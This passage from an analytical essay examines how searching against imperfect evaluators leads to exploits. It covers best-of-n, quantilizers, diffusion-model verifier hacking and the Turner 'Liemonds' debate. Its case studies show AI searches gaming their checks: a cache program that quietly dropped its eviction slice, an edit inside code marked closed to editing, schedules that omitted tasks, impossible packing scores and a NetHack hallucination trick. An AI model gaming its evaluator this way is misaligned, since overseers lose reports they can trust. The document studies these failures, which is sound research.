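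The models in both experiments are far weaker than today's, so a peak at 400 samples should not serve as a rule of thumb. The general condition for a peak does not depend on the model. Let $r(u)$ be the average true value of options at score percentile $u$. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the expected true value of the winner peaks at the $n$ for which

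$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,\big(1 + n \ln u\big)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0 .$$

The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is positive only for percentiles above $e^{-1/n}$, which for $n = 100$ is roughly the top 1%. Drawing another sample shifts probability from options below that level to options above it, and this stops helping when the options above are no better on average than those below.

To see how early this can happen, suppose that true value equals the percentile, except that the top-scoring one in 10,000 options are exploits worth nothing. The expected true value of the winner is then

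$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-p)^{n+1}, \qquad p = 0.0001 ,$$

which peaks near $n = 1/\sqrt{p}$, or 100 draws. At that point, the planner gets 98% of the maximum value, and its chance of picking an exploit is only 1%. By 10,000 draws, the expected value has fallen to 37%. The planner should stop long before it is likely to meet an exploit, because the first hundred draws have already secured nearly all the real improvement.

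Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derived a guarantee that doesn't require the shape of $r$. They measure an evaluator by its pairwise error $\varepsilon$, the share of pairs of ordinary draws that it ranks the wrong way round. They measure the planner by its win rate, the probability that its choice is truly better than one ordinary draw. Compared with any rival way of choosing, best-of-$n$ loses at most a constant times

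$$n\,\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon) \;+\; \text{the rival's advantage from options too rare for } n \text{ draws} .$$

As $n$ grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so an intermediate $n$ is best. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no other method that only draws and scores options can beat best-of-$n$ with this $n$ by more than a logarithmic factor. Earlier theory found best-of-$n$ suboptimal, but by average true value instead of win rate.

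The guarantee is weak for realistic evaluators. If an evaluator misranks 1% of pairs, the first term is 4.6 at 100 draws, which is too large to be informative because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The bound allows for all the errors being at the top of the ranking, and evaluators whose errors are more spread out will do better. Win rate is also a lenient standard for a planner, because a disastrous plan counts as one lost comparison, the same as a plan slightly worse than average.

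### Measurements with image generators

Experiments on image generators have compared best-of-$n$ with step-by-step search directly, and the results seem at first to contradict the linear example. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections. The starting noise determines the picture, so searching for good starting noise can improve the picture. The paper tests best-of-$n$ over independent noises, which it calls random search, although this differs from the random search in Square Attack. It also tests a local search, which scores a few slight variations of the current noise, moves to the best one and repeats.

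In tests on ImageNet classes, the evaluator was a classifier that scored each picture by how strongly it assigned the picture to the intended class. Best-of-$n$ produced pictures that showed their class more clearly but grew more alike as $n$ increased. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking and attribute it partly to searching over all possible noise. The local search lost less variety.

One reason is that the evaluator scores each picture alone, so its scores don't measure how varied a set of pictures is. Local search keeps each picture close to its own random starting point, so the set stays varied whichever kinds of pictures the evaluator scores highly.

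The other reason is that this local search was weaker, and a search that raises the score less will usually also exploit the evaluator less. On DrawBench, a set of 200 text prompts, Ma and colleagues allowed each method about 96 pictures per prompt. Guided by ImageReward, an evaluator that predicts human preferences, best-of-$n$ raised the ImageReward score from 0.97 to 1.58, and local search raised it to 1.50. Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, found a wider gap with only 12 pictures per prompt. Their evaluator's score rose from 0.12 to 0.60 with best-of-$n$ and to 0.42 with local search.

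The adaptive planner in the linear example measured many slopes, combined them and then moved a long way. Ma's local search on DrawBench compared two variations at a time and took a short step to the better one. If the planner took 48 steps of length 5 this way, its error would rise by only about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for the best of 96 independent draws. With steps of length 10, the local search would do slightly better than the independent draws. Whether adaptive search beats sampling at small budgets therefore depends on how it uses its queries.

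Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, tested a more efficient step-by-step search. Their generator builds a picture in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. At each stage, beam search completes each of three partial pictures in ten ways, scores the 30 results and keeps the three best beginnings. The table shows both studies' results on DrawBench when the search was guided by an aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward serve only as checks here.

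| Study | Search | Pictures per prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | None | 1 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-$n$ | 96 | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | Local search | 96 | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Riise and colleagues | None | 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Riise and colleagues | Best-of-$n$ | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
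| Riise and colleagues | Beam search | 390 | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Beam search reached a much higher aesthetic score than best-of-$n$ with the same number of pictures, and still scored 7.38 with half as many. Its pictures matched the prompt no worse than those from best-of-$n$, and their ImageReward was higher. So a search that raises the score further doesn't always do more harm on other measures. In the two best-of-$n$ rows, choosing among hundreds of pictures from a good generator lowered CLIPScore by only 0.02 to 0.04, which also supports the writer who bet on the faces.

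The evaluator mattered more than the search method. Ma and colleagues tested whether pictures show the textures named in the prompt. Selecting pictures by aesthetic score lowered the result from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting them by ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

With white-box access, a local search can exploit the evaluator's errors more directly. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the gradient of an image classifier to steer the generation of pictures, then used a classifier to pick the best of several results. When the same classifier did the steering and the picking, a separate classifier recognized the intended class in 35.8% of the pictures selected from sets of eight. This rose to 49.2% when a second classifier did the picking. Evidently, the gradient had produced some pictures that suited only the first classifier,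 and the second filtered many of them out.

Gradients don't always help, though. On ImageNet, Ma's team found no significant advantage for a search that followed the true gradient back through the whole generation process, even though it took more computation. The slope of the score may change too quickly from one starting noise to another for long moves to improve the score, which would violate the main assumption of the linear example.

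### Quantilizers

With best-of-$n$, drawing more options eventually makes the result worse, which is awkward for a planner with plenty of computing power. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a rule that avoids this. A quantilizer draws many options, keeps the top share $q$ by score and picks one of those at random. With $q = 1\%$ and 10,000 draws, it picks at random from the best 100.

The rule makes no option more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the proposal distribution. For any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, it follows that

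$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{proposals}}[c] .$$

If ordinary proposals cause \$1 of unnoticed damage on average, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ causes at most \$100 on average. This bound holds whatever the evaluator's errors are, and nobody has to know how much damage each proposal would cause. If one proposal in a million is an exploit, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking one, however many options it draws.

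Sriraman and Block derived essentially the same rule in a different way. They asked which selection rule gets the highest average score when it is penalized for making options more than $M$ times as likely as before, and found that it draws from the top $1/M$ by score. In their guarantee, the term for the evaluator's errors becomes $M\varepsilon$, which no longer grows with the number of draws $n$. The draws add only an error of $1/n$, which shrinks as $n$ increases.

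A quantilizer is not much safer than best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ both make no option more than 100 times as likely as it is in an ordinary draw, so the same bound on expected harm applies to both. By the evaluator's ranking, best-of-100 beats an ordinary draw 99.0% of the time, and the quantilizer does so 99.5% of the time. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-$n$ to remain the more common method where developers can control the number of draws. Someone has to set the limit for either method, and the right setting depends on an error rate that is hard to measure.

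The bound on expected harm is also useful only if the proposals are reasonably safe to begin with. If only one proposal in a million accomplishes the task, the planner needs a $q$ of about one in a million to have a good chance of success, and the bound then allows a million times the expected harm of a random proposal. The risk is still at most 0.1% if harmful plans that score equally well occur once in a billion proposals, but the bound offers no protection if they are as common as the successful plans.

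## Does a planner look for the evaluator's errors?

All of an attacker's gains on an image classifier come from the classifier's errors, but a planner's score can also rise because its plan has improved. How closely a planner resembles an attacker therefore depends partly on how much of its gain comes from better plans and how much from the evaluator's errors, which we can calculate for simple cases. It also depends on what the planner aims at and which plans it considers, and alignment writers disagree about both.

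### How a gain in score divides

Let $g_V$ and $g_E$ be the gradients, at the current plan, of the two parts of the score $S$: true value $V$ and evaluator error $E$. The planner takes a small step of length $\eta$ in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is the direction of $g_V + g_E$. The two parts of the score then change by

$$\Delta V = \eta\,\frac{\lVert g_V\rVert^2 + g_V\cdot g_E}{\lVert g_V+g_E\rVert}, \qquad \Delta E = \eta\,\frac{\lVert g_E\rVert^2 + g_V\cdot g_E}{\lVert g_V+g_E\rVert}.$$

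If the two slopes are perpendicular, $g_V\cdot g_E$ is zero and the gain splits between value and error in proportion to the squares of their slopes. With a value slope of 3 and an error slope of 1, the ratio is 9 to 1, so 90% of the gain is real. If the value slope falls to 0.5 while the error slope stays at 1, the ratio is 0.25 to 1 and 20% of the gain is real. When no real improvement is left, the whole gain is error, as it is for an attacker.

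If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to what makes a plan good, perpendicular slopes are a reasonable first assumption. Two unrelated directions in a space of 1,000 quantities typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

Suppose that over a whole climb, the value slope starts at 3 and falls by 1 for every unit the planner moves in the direction of better plans, while the error slope stays at 1. True value then peaks 4.5 above where it started.

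| Error gained so far | True value gained so far | Share of the next gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.89 | 55% |
| 2 | 4.42 | 14% |
| 5 | 4.50 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 4.50 | almost 0 |

The planner makes nearly all of its real progress early, but by the last row the score has risen by 14.5, more than three times the real gain. In this model, too much search wastes computing time and misleads anyone who relies on the score, but it doesn't make the plan worse.

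The same division holds on average for a planner that has no gradient, makes small random changes and keeps those that raise the score, provided that it is equally likely to change the plan in any direction. If its typical change has size $s_V$ along the value slope and $s_E$ along the error slope, the real share becomes

$$\frac{s_V^2\,\lVert g_V\rVert^2}{s_V^2\,\lVert g_V\rVert^2 + s_E^2\,\lVert g_E\rVert^2}.$$

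Suppose the factory program's designers allow only the kinds of change that experienced schedulers make, so its changes are a third as large along the error slope as along the value slope. With a value slope of 0.5 and an error slope of 1, this raises the real share from 20% to 69%. A program that has learned to favour whatever raised the score in the past could have the opposite bias. Two planners with the same evaluator can therefore differ greatly in how much they exploit it, and much of the disagreement among alignment writers is in effect about the sizes of $s_V$ and $s_E$.

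### When a gain in error costs true value

The plan gets worse only if the value slope and the error slope point partly in opposite directions, so that the cosine $c$ of the angle between them is negative. In that case, true value falls when the value slope is smaller than $|c|$ times the error slope.

Suppose $c = -0.5$ and the error slope is 1. While the value slope is 3, true value rises as the planner climbs, and the error shrinks slightly. At a value slope of 0.5, true value stops rising and the entire gain in score is error. At 0.25, the planner loses about 0.08 of true value for every unit of score it gains.

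An error that slopes against true value isn't always harmful. If an evaluator understates every difference between plans by a fifth, its error is $-0.2V$, where $V$ is true value, and the two slope in exactly opposite directions. But the score is $0.8V$, so the planner still climbs towards better plans. True value falls only if the error is steep enough to outweigh the change in true value and reverse the direction of the step.

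A limited budget can easily make it that steep. Suppose the factory's evaluator counts output and ignores inspections. An hour of production is worth 3, and an hour of inspection is worth 5 because it prevents breakdowns. If staff hours were unlimited, ignoring inspections would do little harm, because the planner would have no reason to cut them. With fixed hours, moving one from inspection to production raises the score by 3 and lowers true value by 2, so the error rises by 5. As long as extra production hours are still worth 3, the score keeps rising until no inspections are left.

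This is the mechanism behind a common warning in alignment writing, that an optimizer tends to push any variable missing from its objective to an extreme. This happens only when there is a tradeoff between the missing variable and the variables in the objective.

Attacks on classifiers can't measure this damage, because the epsilon limit keeps true value constant.

### Exploits without a gradual path

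Slopes describe small steps, and some exploits are far from any sensible plan. One example is the schedule that puts every inspection on the last night of the month. The evaluator might give a low score to a schedule with three or four inspections in one night, because it learned from past schedules that this causes overtime. But forty inspections in one night are unlike anything in its training data, and it might score that schedule very highly. A program that moves one inspection at a time and keeps only improvements would reject the early moves toward that schedule and never reach it.

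A planner that writes its plans in words could propose "do all inspections on the last night" as a single option and discover the high score with one query. The number of queries needed to reach an exploit therefore depends on how the planner represents its options. A planner that reasons about the world can move to a very different plan in one step, and the best-known example in this dispute involves such a step.

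### Diamonds and Liemonds

The two writers who disagreed about sampling pictures of faces were arguing over the broader question of where an adversary would come from if nobody is attacking the system. One of them answered that the adversary is the agent's own planning module, which searches for whatever gets a high score from the agent's evaluator, its value function.

The writer gave the example of an agent with three networks. One predicts how the world will respond to actions, one suggests promising actions, and one rates the resulting states. A tree search combines them and picks the action with the best expected rating. According to the writer, models trained only to imitate people are an exception because they have no planning module, and they need protection only from users who try to trick them.

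To illustrate the danger, the writer invented "Liemonds", fakes that the value function counts as diamonds. If a diamond costs \$100 to make and a Liemond costs \$1, an agent with \$1 million can make 10,000 diamonds or a million Liemonds. The second plan scores a hundred times higher but is worth nothing to the people who wanted diamonds. The agent arrives at this plan by making as much as it can of what the value function counts, and does not need to tamper with the function or deceive anybody.

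The argument holds only if the evaluator has errors that score highly, a search can find them, the agent aims at a high score, and the agent thinks of plans that lead to the errors.

Attacks on undefended image classifiers show that the classifiers make errors and that scores alone are enough to find them. In *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts from the Alignment Forum, DaemonicSigil expects that any network trained to imitate a value function with many inputs will also make errors, wrongly giving a high value in many cases.

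But the diamond argument requires more than most attacks demonstrate. An untargeted attack ends as soon as a wrong class outscores the right one. To change a planner's decision, an exploit has to outscore the best honest plan the planner has found. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, and an ordinary photograph of a gibbon may already score 0.99, so a false gibbon could outscore it by at most 0.01. Liemonds beat diamonds by a factor of a hundred because the example has no ceiling on the score. Where an evaluator has a ceiling and good plans can reach it, an exploit can at best tie with them.

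### Whether an agent aims at a high score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that evaluators have errors that a capable search will find. In 2022 he put the chance that people will train an evaluator secure against an agent of similar intelligence at about 5%, or about 10% if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. He denies that agents in general try to find these errors, but thinks they do under two designs. In one, the agent's goal is to get high outputs from an evaluator, which he calls a grader. In the other, the agent picks the best of all possible plans.

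Turner explains the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about what she would rate as hard work, so he plans by consulting his mental model of her. As he gets cleverer, he notices that plans involving the gym teacher get slightly better ratings because his mother has a crush on the teacher. Eventually he discovers that if he scribbles certain marks on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. In the other version, she makes him care about working hard. He may still judge plans by how much work they involve, but he has no use for the scribbles.

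A planner can therefore use an evaluator without searching for whatever would maximize its output. For example, someone might think of five things to do with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. His sense of how fun each one sounds is a kind of evaluator, but he isn't searching for whatever would make that feeling as strong as possible.

*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, another of Turner's essays, develops this into a theory of values, which it describes as influences on thought built up by past rewards. One example is a liking for candy, which directs a person's planning in certain situations. Many plans lead to candy, so the liking can do this without being right about every conceivable case. The essay's central claim is that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against", so a value doesn't have to withstand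 a search for its weak points if nobody is trying to maximize it.

One critic objected that this compares a flawed evaluator with a perfectly instilled value. The mother might accidentally raise a boy who values doing hard things, so he takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The critic argued that both approaches aim at a slightly wrong target, and that strong planning makes the error matter.

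Turner answers that small differences in values are much less dangerous than errors in an evaluator. In his example, two people obsessed with diamonds will both make diamonds if they become extremely capable, even if one prefers pink stones and the other white, but an agent devoted to ratings of diamond-making plans will not. The critic replied that it depends on the size of the discrepancy, and could imagine good ratings being closer to the intended goal than a poorly instilled value. Turner's comparison doesn't answer that, because he chose an example in which the difference in values is small.

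Attack results don't show whether a trained agent would look for the evaluator's errors. An attacker's program maximizes the score because somebody wrote it to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* grades a system's ability to exploit another model separately from its incentive to do so. When a helper model supplies examples for the main system to imitate, the main system gets a medium grade for its ability to exploit the helper and a low grade for incentive. Attack results could help check only the ability grade.

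### Where the two sides agree

For some designs, there is little left to dispute. If a program's outermost loop collects a very large number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the program maximizes the score regardless of what its parts have learned. Turner argues that developers shouldn't build such programs, an argument that assumes the programs would find the evaluator's errors.

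The writer with the diamond example proposed a softer rule, which gives every possible course of events $h$ a probability of

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}} ,$$

where $U$ is the evaluator's score and a lower $T$ favours high scores more strongly. The other writer, who took Turner's side, agreed that an agent built this way would need an evaluator without serious errors.

The softer rule gives some protection when exploits are rare and only moderately overrated. Suppose $T = 1$ and there are a million honest plans that score 8 and one exploit that scores 20. The exploit has as much weight as $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, honest plans, so the agent picks it 14% of the time. If the exploit scores 30, the agent picks it 99.97% of the time. In general, the agent picks the exploit more than half the time once the exploit's lead in score, divided by $T$, exceeds the natural logarithm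 of the number of honest plans. At $T = 1$, that threshold is a lead of 13.8 for a million honest plans and, because the logarithm grows slowly, only 27.6 for a trillion.

Turner's defender thought that nobody could run such an agent because there are far too many possible plans to score. The reply was that some models of the world have a simple enough structure for an algorithm called belief propagation to draw from this distribution without listing every plan. That algorithm gives the same result as a full search, including the exploits. A network that only approximates the search will miss some plans, but there is no general reason to expect those to be the exploits. The objection is therefore sound against scoring every plan individually, but much weaker against methods that get the same result without doing so.

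### Which plans a trained agent thinks of

The disagreement is sharper for agents that learn how to plan. In a common design called actor–critic, one network (the actor) chooses actions and a second (the critic) rates them. The actor learns from these ratings but may never use the critic at run time.

Turner's defender argued that such an actor has no particular tendency towards exploits. Training rewarded it for real diamonds, so it learned the habits that lead to them, such as studying geology or asking at jewellery shops. Making Liemonds takes different steps. The actor might accept one if somebody handed it over, but it is no more likely to set out to make Liemonds than to make anything else it has never made. In the earlier formula, its proposals have a large $s_V$ and a small $s_E$.

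The first of two replies is that the actor's training signal carries information about the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, actions that produce blue diamonds get stronger reinforcement, and the actor comes to favour blueness. If it is then in a room with a bucket of blue paint, it may paint the diamonds. The preference is already in its own weights, so it doesn't need to inspect the critic.

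The other reply is that an intelligent agent doesn't only repeat what worked before. People came to value saving lives by dealing with ordinary living bodies, yet some now pay to have their heads frozen in the hope that a computer will one day run their minds. Nothing in the experience that formed this value suggested that plan. A planner that can invent a new kind of motor can presumably also think of a new way to fool the evaluator, and will notice that it scores well.

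The two writers also disagreed about how training affects a habit of trying odd tricks. Suppose the actor happens on an error in the critic about once every 100 training steps, and human feedback takes another 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, the trick earns high ratings and the habit gets stronger. The correction then changes the critic, but nothing ever penalizes the habit. Turner's defender answered that training reinforces honest habits all the time, so the habit of trying tricks steadily loses relative influence. The outcome depends on the size of the rewards for tricks. In this example, tricks are rewarded half of the time, so their rewards need to be only about twice as large as those for honest work to keep up. The diamond example assumes they are a hundred times as large.

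The writer who raised the problem suggested that developers could send the penalty to the actor as well as to the critic, but expected this to make the agent explore less during training. The writer also doubted that what the agent learned would apply to new kinds of errors.

A trained agent's aims also matter less if the exploit turns up during training. If one attempt in a million is an exploit, a training run of ten million attempts will almost certainly include one. If the evaluator rewards it, exploits will become more common in later attempts. Turner's argument is strongest for exploits that are too rare to appear in training and that only a deliberate search would find.

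Attacks on classifiers cannot show which of these accounts is correct, because attackers choose their own proposal distributions. Better evidence would come from agents whose evaluators have known errors, if the agents never encountered those errors in training and were then given the chance to exploit them.

### Whether an agent can avoid its own errors

Turner also expects a reflective agent, one that can think about how it plans, to avoid searches that would fool it. Before comparing plans, the agent can consider what would happen if it chose them by a given method. If it generated every plan it could imagine and took the one with the highest score, it would probably end up with a plan that exploits the agent's own misjudgements. An agent that wants diamonds therefore has a reason to reject that method.

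Critics answered that leaving out the bad plans requires knowing which plans are bad, and that knowing this would be halfway to solving the problem. This is only partly right, because an agent can distrust a method without identifying any bad plans. If a genie offered you a 30,000-word book written to convince you as strongly as possible that it contained the solution to some problem, you would have good reason to doubt it even if you hadn't found a mistake.

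DaemonicSigil suggests another filter that works without a list of bad plans. The agent evaluates each plan twice, and the second time it adds noise to the parts of its world model that represent people. It discards any plan that fails the second evaluation, because such a plan probably depends on steering people's behaviour very precisely, as manipulation does. It would presumably also discard some honest plans, such as a schedule that relies on a skilled night shift working exactly as usual.

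The more serious difficulty is that an agent can avoid only what it would itself recognize as an error. Let $A$ be the value that the agent would give a plan after careful reflection. The evaluator error then splits into two parts:

$$S - V = (S - A) + (A - V).$$

Suppose the factory program gives a schedule a quick score of 100 but would lower it to 60 after a careful simulation, and the schedule is worth 50 by the standard of the program's designers. The program has a reason to remove the first 40 points of error, because they lead it to schedules it would not choose after a careful simulation. It has no such reason to remove the last 10, because the careful simulation also counts them as real value.

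The dispute over Liemonds is about which part of the error they belong to. Turner's defender imagined an agent with a rough idea of diamonds, which it improves by investigating the word and the things people use it for. Reflection protects this agent, because it would eventually learn that Liemonds don't count and be glad to have avoided them. The other writer imagined an agent whose settled values include Liemonds. Reflection makes this agent more effective at the wrong task. It sensibly refuses to simulate a hostile intelligence that might manipulate it, then compares research on diamonds with research on Liemonds and picks Liemonds because they take fewer resources.

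Even the first agent can make serious mistakes. In one case put to Turner, the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that surgery would help him concentrate and asks a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the boy would be overestimating the plan's value, but he claims that the boy should encounter fewer such overestimates because he isn't looking for them.

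Turner also allows that one part of a mind can exploit another. Someone who wants a gold-plated laptop may tell himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and help others. His desire for luxury leads him to look for arguments that appeal to his generosity. Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to resolve such conflicts. If he is wrong, an agent without a grader-like goal could still contain the kind of search he warns about.

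### Searching less

Some critics thought that Turner had only made the search smaller. They argued that an agent that rules out most possible plans still picks the best-looking one that remains, which may be an exploit. Even if restrictions on its thinking removed nearly all the exploits, it would still be searching for one.

Turner replied that "maximizing" is a misleading word for someone who considers about three plans before going to the store. The difference in degree is large, because choosing among three options applies at most 1.6 bits of selection, and an exploit that makes up one proposal in a million is still extremely unlikely to be chosen.

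However, the scheduler's past learning affects which three plans come to mind. If years of learning have made a certain kind of plan a million times more likely to come to mind, that is 20 bits of selection before the final choice begins. Learning from what the factory actually produced selects largely for true value, whereas learning from the evaluator's predictions selects for the score, including its errors, and considering only three schedules at the end does not undo that.

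People are the obvious test, since they plan roughly the way Turner describes. One critic pointed out that people still fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies, and that a very capable AI might do as much searching as a whole society. Turner answered that most of these cases involve other people deliberately trying to persuade. The critic thought that many such ideologies began with someone honestly trying to answer a hard question, and Turner accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed. These examples show that limited search sometimes fails, but they don't give the failure rate needed to compare it with a harder search.

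Turner thinks an agent that searches less has an economic advantage over one that searches more. A planner that considers every possible input has to use computing power to generate plans that would fool it, and then more to defend itself against them. An agent that never thinks of those plans saves that computing power. This is Turner's reply to a last objection, that if two companies start with equal resources, the one whose planner considers far more options may win the market whatever the risks.

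He is probably right about searches that try to cover everything, but companies have to choose between less extreme amounts of search. At those levels, some evaluator errors hurt a company against its competitors and others help it. If a factory's planner exploits a mistake in the sales forecast, the factory will lose money and presumably correct the evaluator. But a factory whose planner has dropped inspections may undercut its rivals for years before the machines fail. If someone else bears the cost of the failures, the market may never correct the error.

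## What happens when programs and plans are searched by score

Evolutionary program search directly tests whether searching for good options finds exploits. A language model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator runs the new version and returns a score, and the search makes further changes to the programs that score highly. The researchers want a better scheduler or geometric construction, and nobody is trying to attack the evaluator. They can also read the winning program to see how it got its score.

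### A cache program that kept everything

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used this kind of search to save memory. A language model that reads a long prompt stores numbers in a cache for every token (a word or piece of a word). The team wanted a short program that picks which tokens to drop from the cache while leaving the model able to answer questions about the prompt. The evaluator measured accuracy on RULER, a test of how well models find and use information in long texts. A mid-sized Qwen model proposed edits to the program through OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search system.

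Two of four 500-iteration runs produced programs that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the full cache. The researchers thought the two scores were suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens were kept and found that the programs had discarded nothing.

The selection function was meant to sort the token positions so that the $k$ most important came last, then return only the last $k$. The language model had deleted the slice `[-k:]`, so the function returned every position. The evaluator did not check the length of the list. When Poudel's team restored the slice, the two scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

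By iteration 1,073 of a later 1,500-iteration run, the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,264, a new program scored 95.6 by dropping the same five characters, this time in a part of the file that comments marked as closed to editing. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention those markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them. This run also can't have had a working length check, because the program would have failed it.

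The evaluator here was a benchmark rather than a learned model, and its error resembles that of the factory evaluator that ignores inspections. It measured accuracy but not memory use, and a program can always raise its accuracy by using more memory. No program in the project that actually compressed to that level scored much above 91, so a program that kept everything was bound to score highest once it appeared.

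The exploit was also much easier to reach than a real improvement. The project's best legitimate program, which scored 84.6 at 88% compression, relied on three measurements of how much attention each token receives. No program in the four 500-iteration runs used any of these measurements, although the interface listed all three. The better of the two repaired programs scored 16 points lower than the best legitimate program, whereas the exploit had added 27 points through one small deletion. The deletion need not have been deliberate, because language models sometimes leave out a few characters when they rewrite code, and selection by score would have kept the change whatever caused it.

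### Exploits in other searches

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion*, running each method 40 times on each task for 200 iterations per run. In one task, the program had to order 100 transactions in each of three workloads so that they finished as early as possible. The evaluator checked the transactions that a schedule contained but not whether any were missing. The highest-scoring program from a method called AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction per workload, dropped the other 297, and scored 21,277. The best complete schedules scored about 4,400.

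Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15% chance in three. But those two runs raised AdaEvolve's average score to 4,766, ahead of the other two methods at 4,255 and 4,229. If both runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, searched for ways to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sum is about 2.636. With GPT-5.2-Codex as the proposer and no safeguard, some programs scored above $10^{10}$. Such totals are impossible because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, about 2.88.

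Ishibashi's team then had a second agent read each program and reject those that exploited the evaluator. It flagged 16.6% of programs in one version of the search and 7.8% in another. It flagged none when the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini proposed the programs, and that model's runs without the second agent produced no impossible scores. The team concludes that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence for a general trend is thin because it comes from two models with two runs per condition, and programs descended from one that exploits the evaluator usually inherit the exploit.

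The detector also was not necessary for finding good packings. When the researchers threw out every score above 3 at the end, the best result from the stronger model's unprotected runs was 2.63599. The runs with the detector matched that result in one version and fell short of it in the other. Such a cutoff works only if exploits produce implausibly high scores, so it would miss a program that falsely reported 2.7.

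*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, an evolutionary algorithm arranged transistors on a circuit board to produce a steady 25 kHz wave. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond measurement to score almost perfectly.

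In another case, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. The agent ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which change how monsters look, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. The evaluator checked only the appearance. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more deeply. If so, an evaluator that weak searches have not exploited may fail under a stronger one.

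Two of the accounts involve learned evaluators. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles and a second model listed the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to cover every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that named impressive skills to simple, unrelated code, and the second copied those names into its lists. Showing the second model only the code fixed this. In the other account, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write text that a sentiment model rated as positive, and eventually it steered every story they tested towards a wedding party.

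| Search | Evaluator | Proposer | Evaluations before the exploit | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache programs | Accuracy on part of a test | Language model editing code | At most 500 in two runs; 1,264 in a third | Score nearly equal to no compression |
| Transaction schedules | Finishing time, with an incomplete validity check | Language model editing code | At most 200 in each of two runs | Score over four times any earlier result |
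| Circle packing | Sum of the radii | Coding agent | Not given; runs averaged 452 or 742 programs | Impossible scores |
| Oscillator circuit | Strength, frequency and steadiness of the signal | Evolutionary algorithm | Not given | Oscilloscope reading |
| NetHack | Check for the Oracle's symbol beside the player | Agent trained by reinforcement | Not given | Review of the agent's play |
| Programming puzzles | Language model that lists skills | Language model writing puzzles | Not given | Not given |
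| Positive stories | Sentiment model | Language model trained by reinforcement | Not given | Stories kept turning into weddings |

Most of these cases are hard to compare with attacks on image classifiers because their evaluation counts are missing. The program searches with known counts needed hundreds of evaluations, in the same range as Square Attack. But this similarity may be a coincidence, because the proposers in these searches had far more information than an attacker who sees only scores.

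### What a language model knows before it searches

A language-model proposer usually reads a description of the task, the current program and some earlier high-scoring programs, and often the error messages too. Ishibashi's agents could also open files and run the evaluation themselves. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can improve the software around an AI agent, gives the model read access to the expected answers as well as the scores. The model cannot write to the evaluation, and the researchers audit its work for signs that it looked up answers.

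If the evaluator is ordinary code, reading it amounts to white-box access. Anyone who reads Poudel's evaluator can see, without querying it, that no line checks the length of the list. Reading a learned evaluator reveals less, because neither its code nor a description of the task shows which strange inputs its weights cause it to score too highly.

A language model's general knowledge also makes some exploits much more likely. Suppose a blind search deletes a random stretch of one to ten characters from a 2,000-character program. There are about 20,000 possible deletions, and only one removes exactly `[-k:]`. A language model tends to add or remove meaningful units of code, so it can reach the same edit far sooner.

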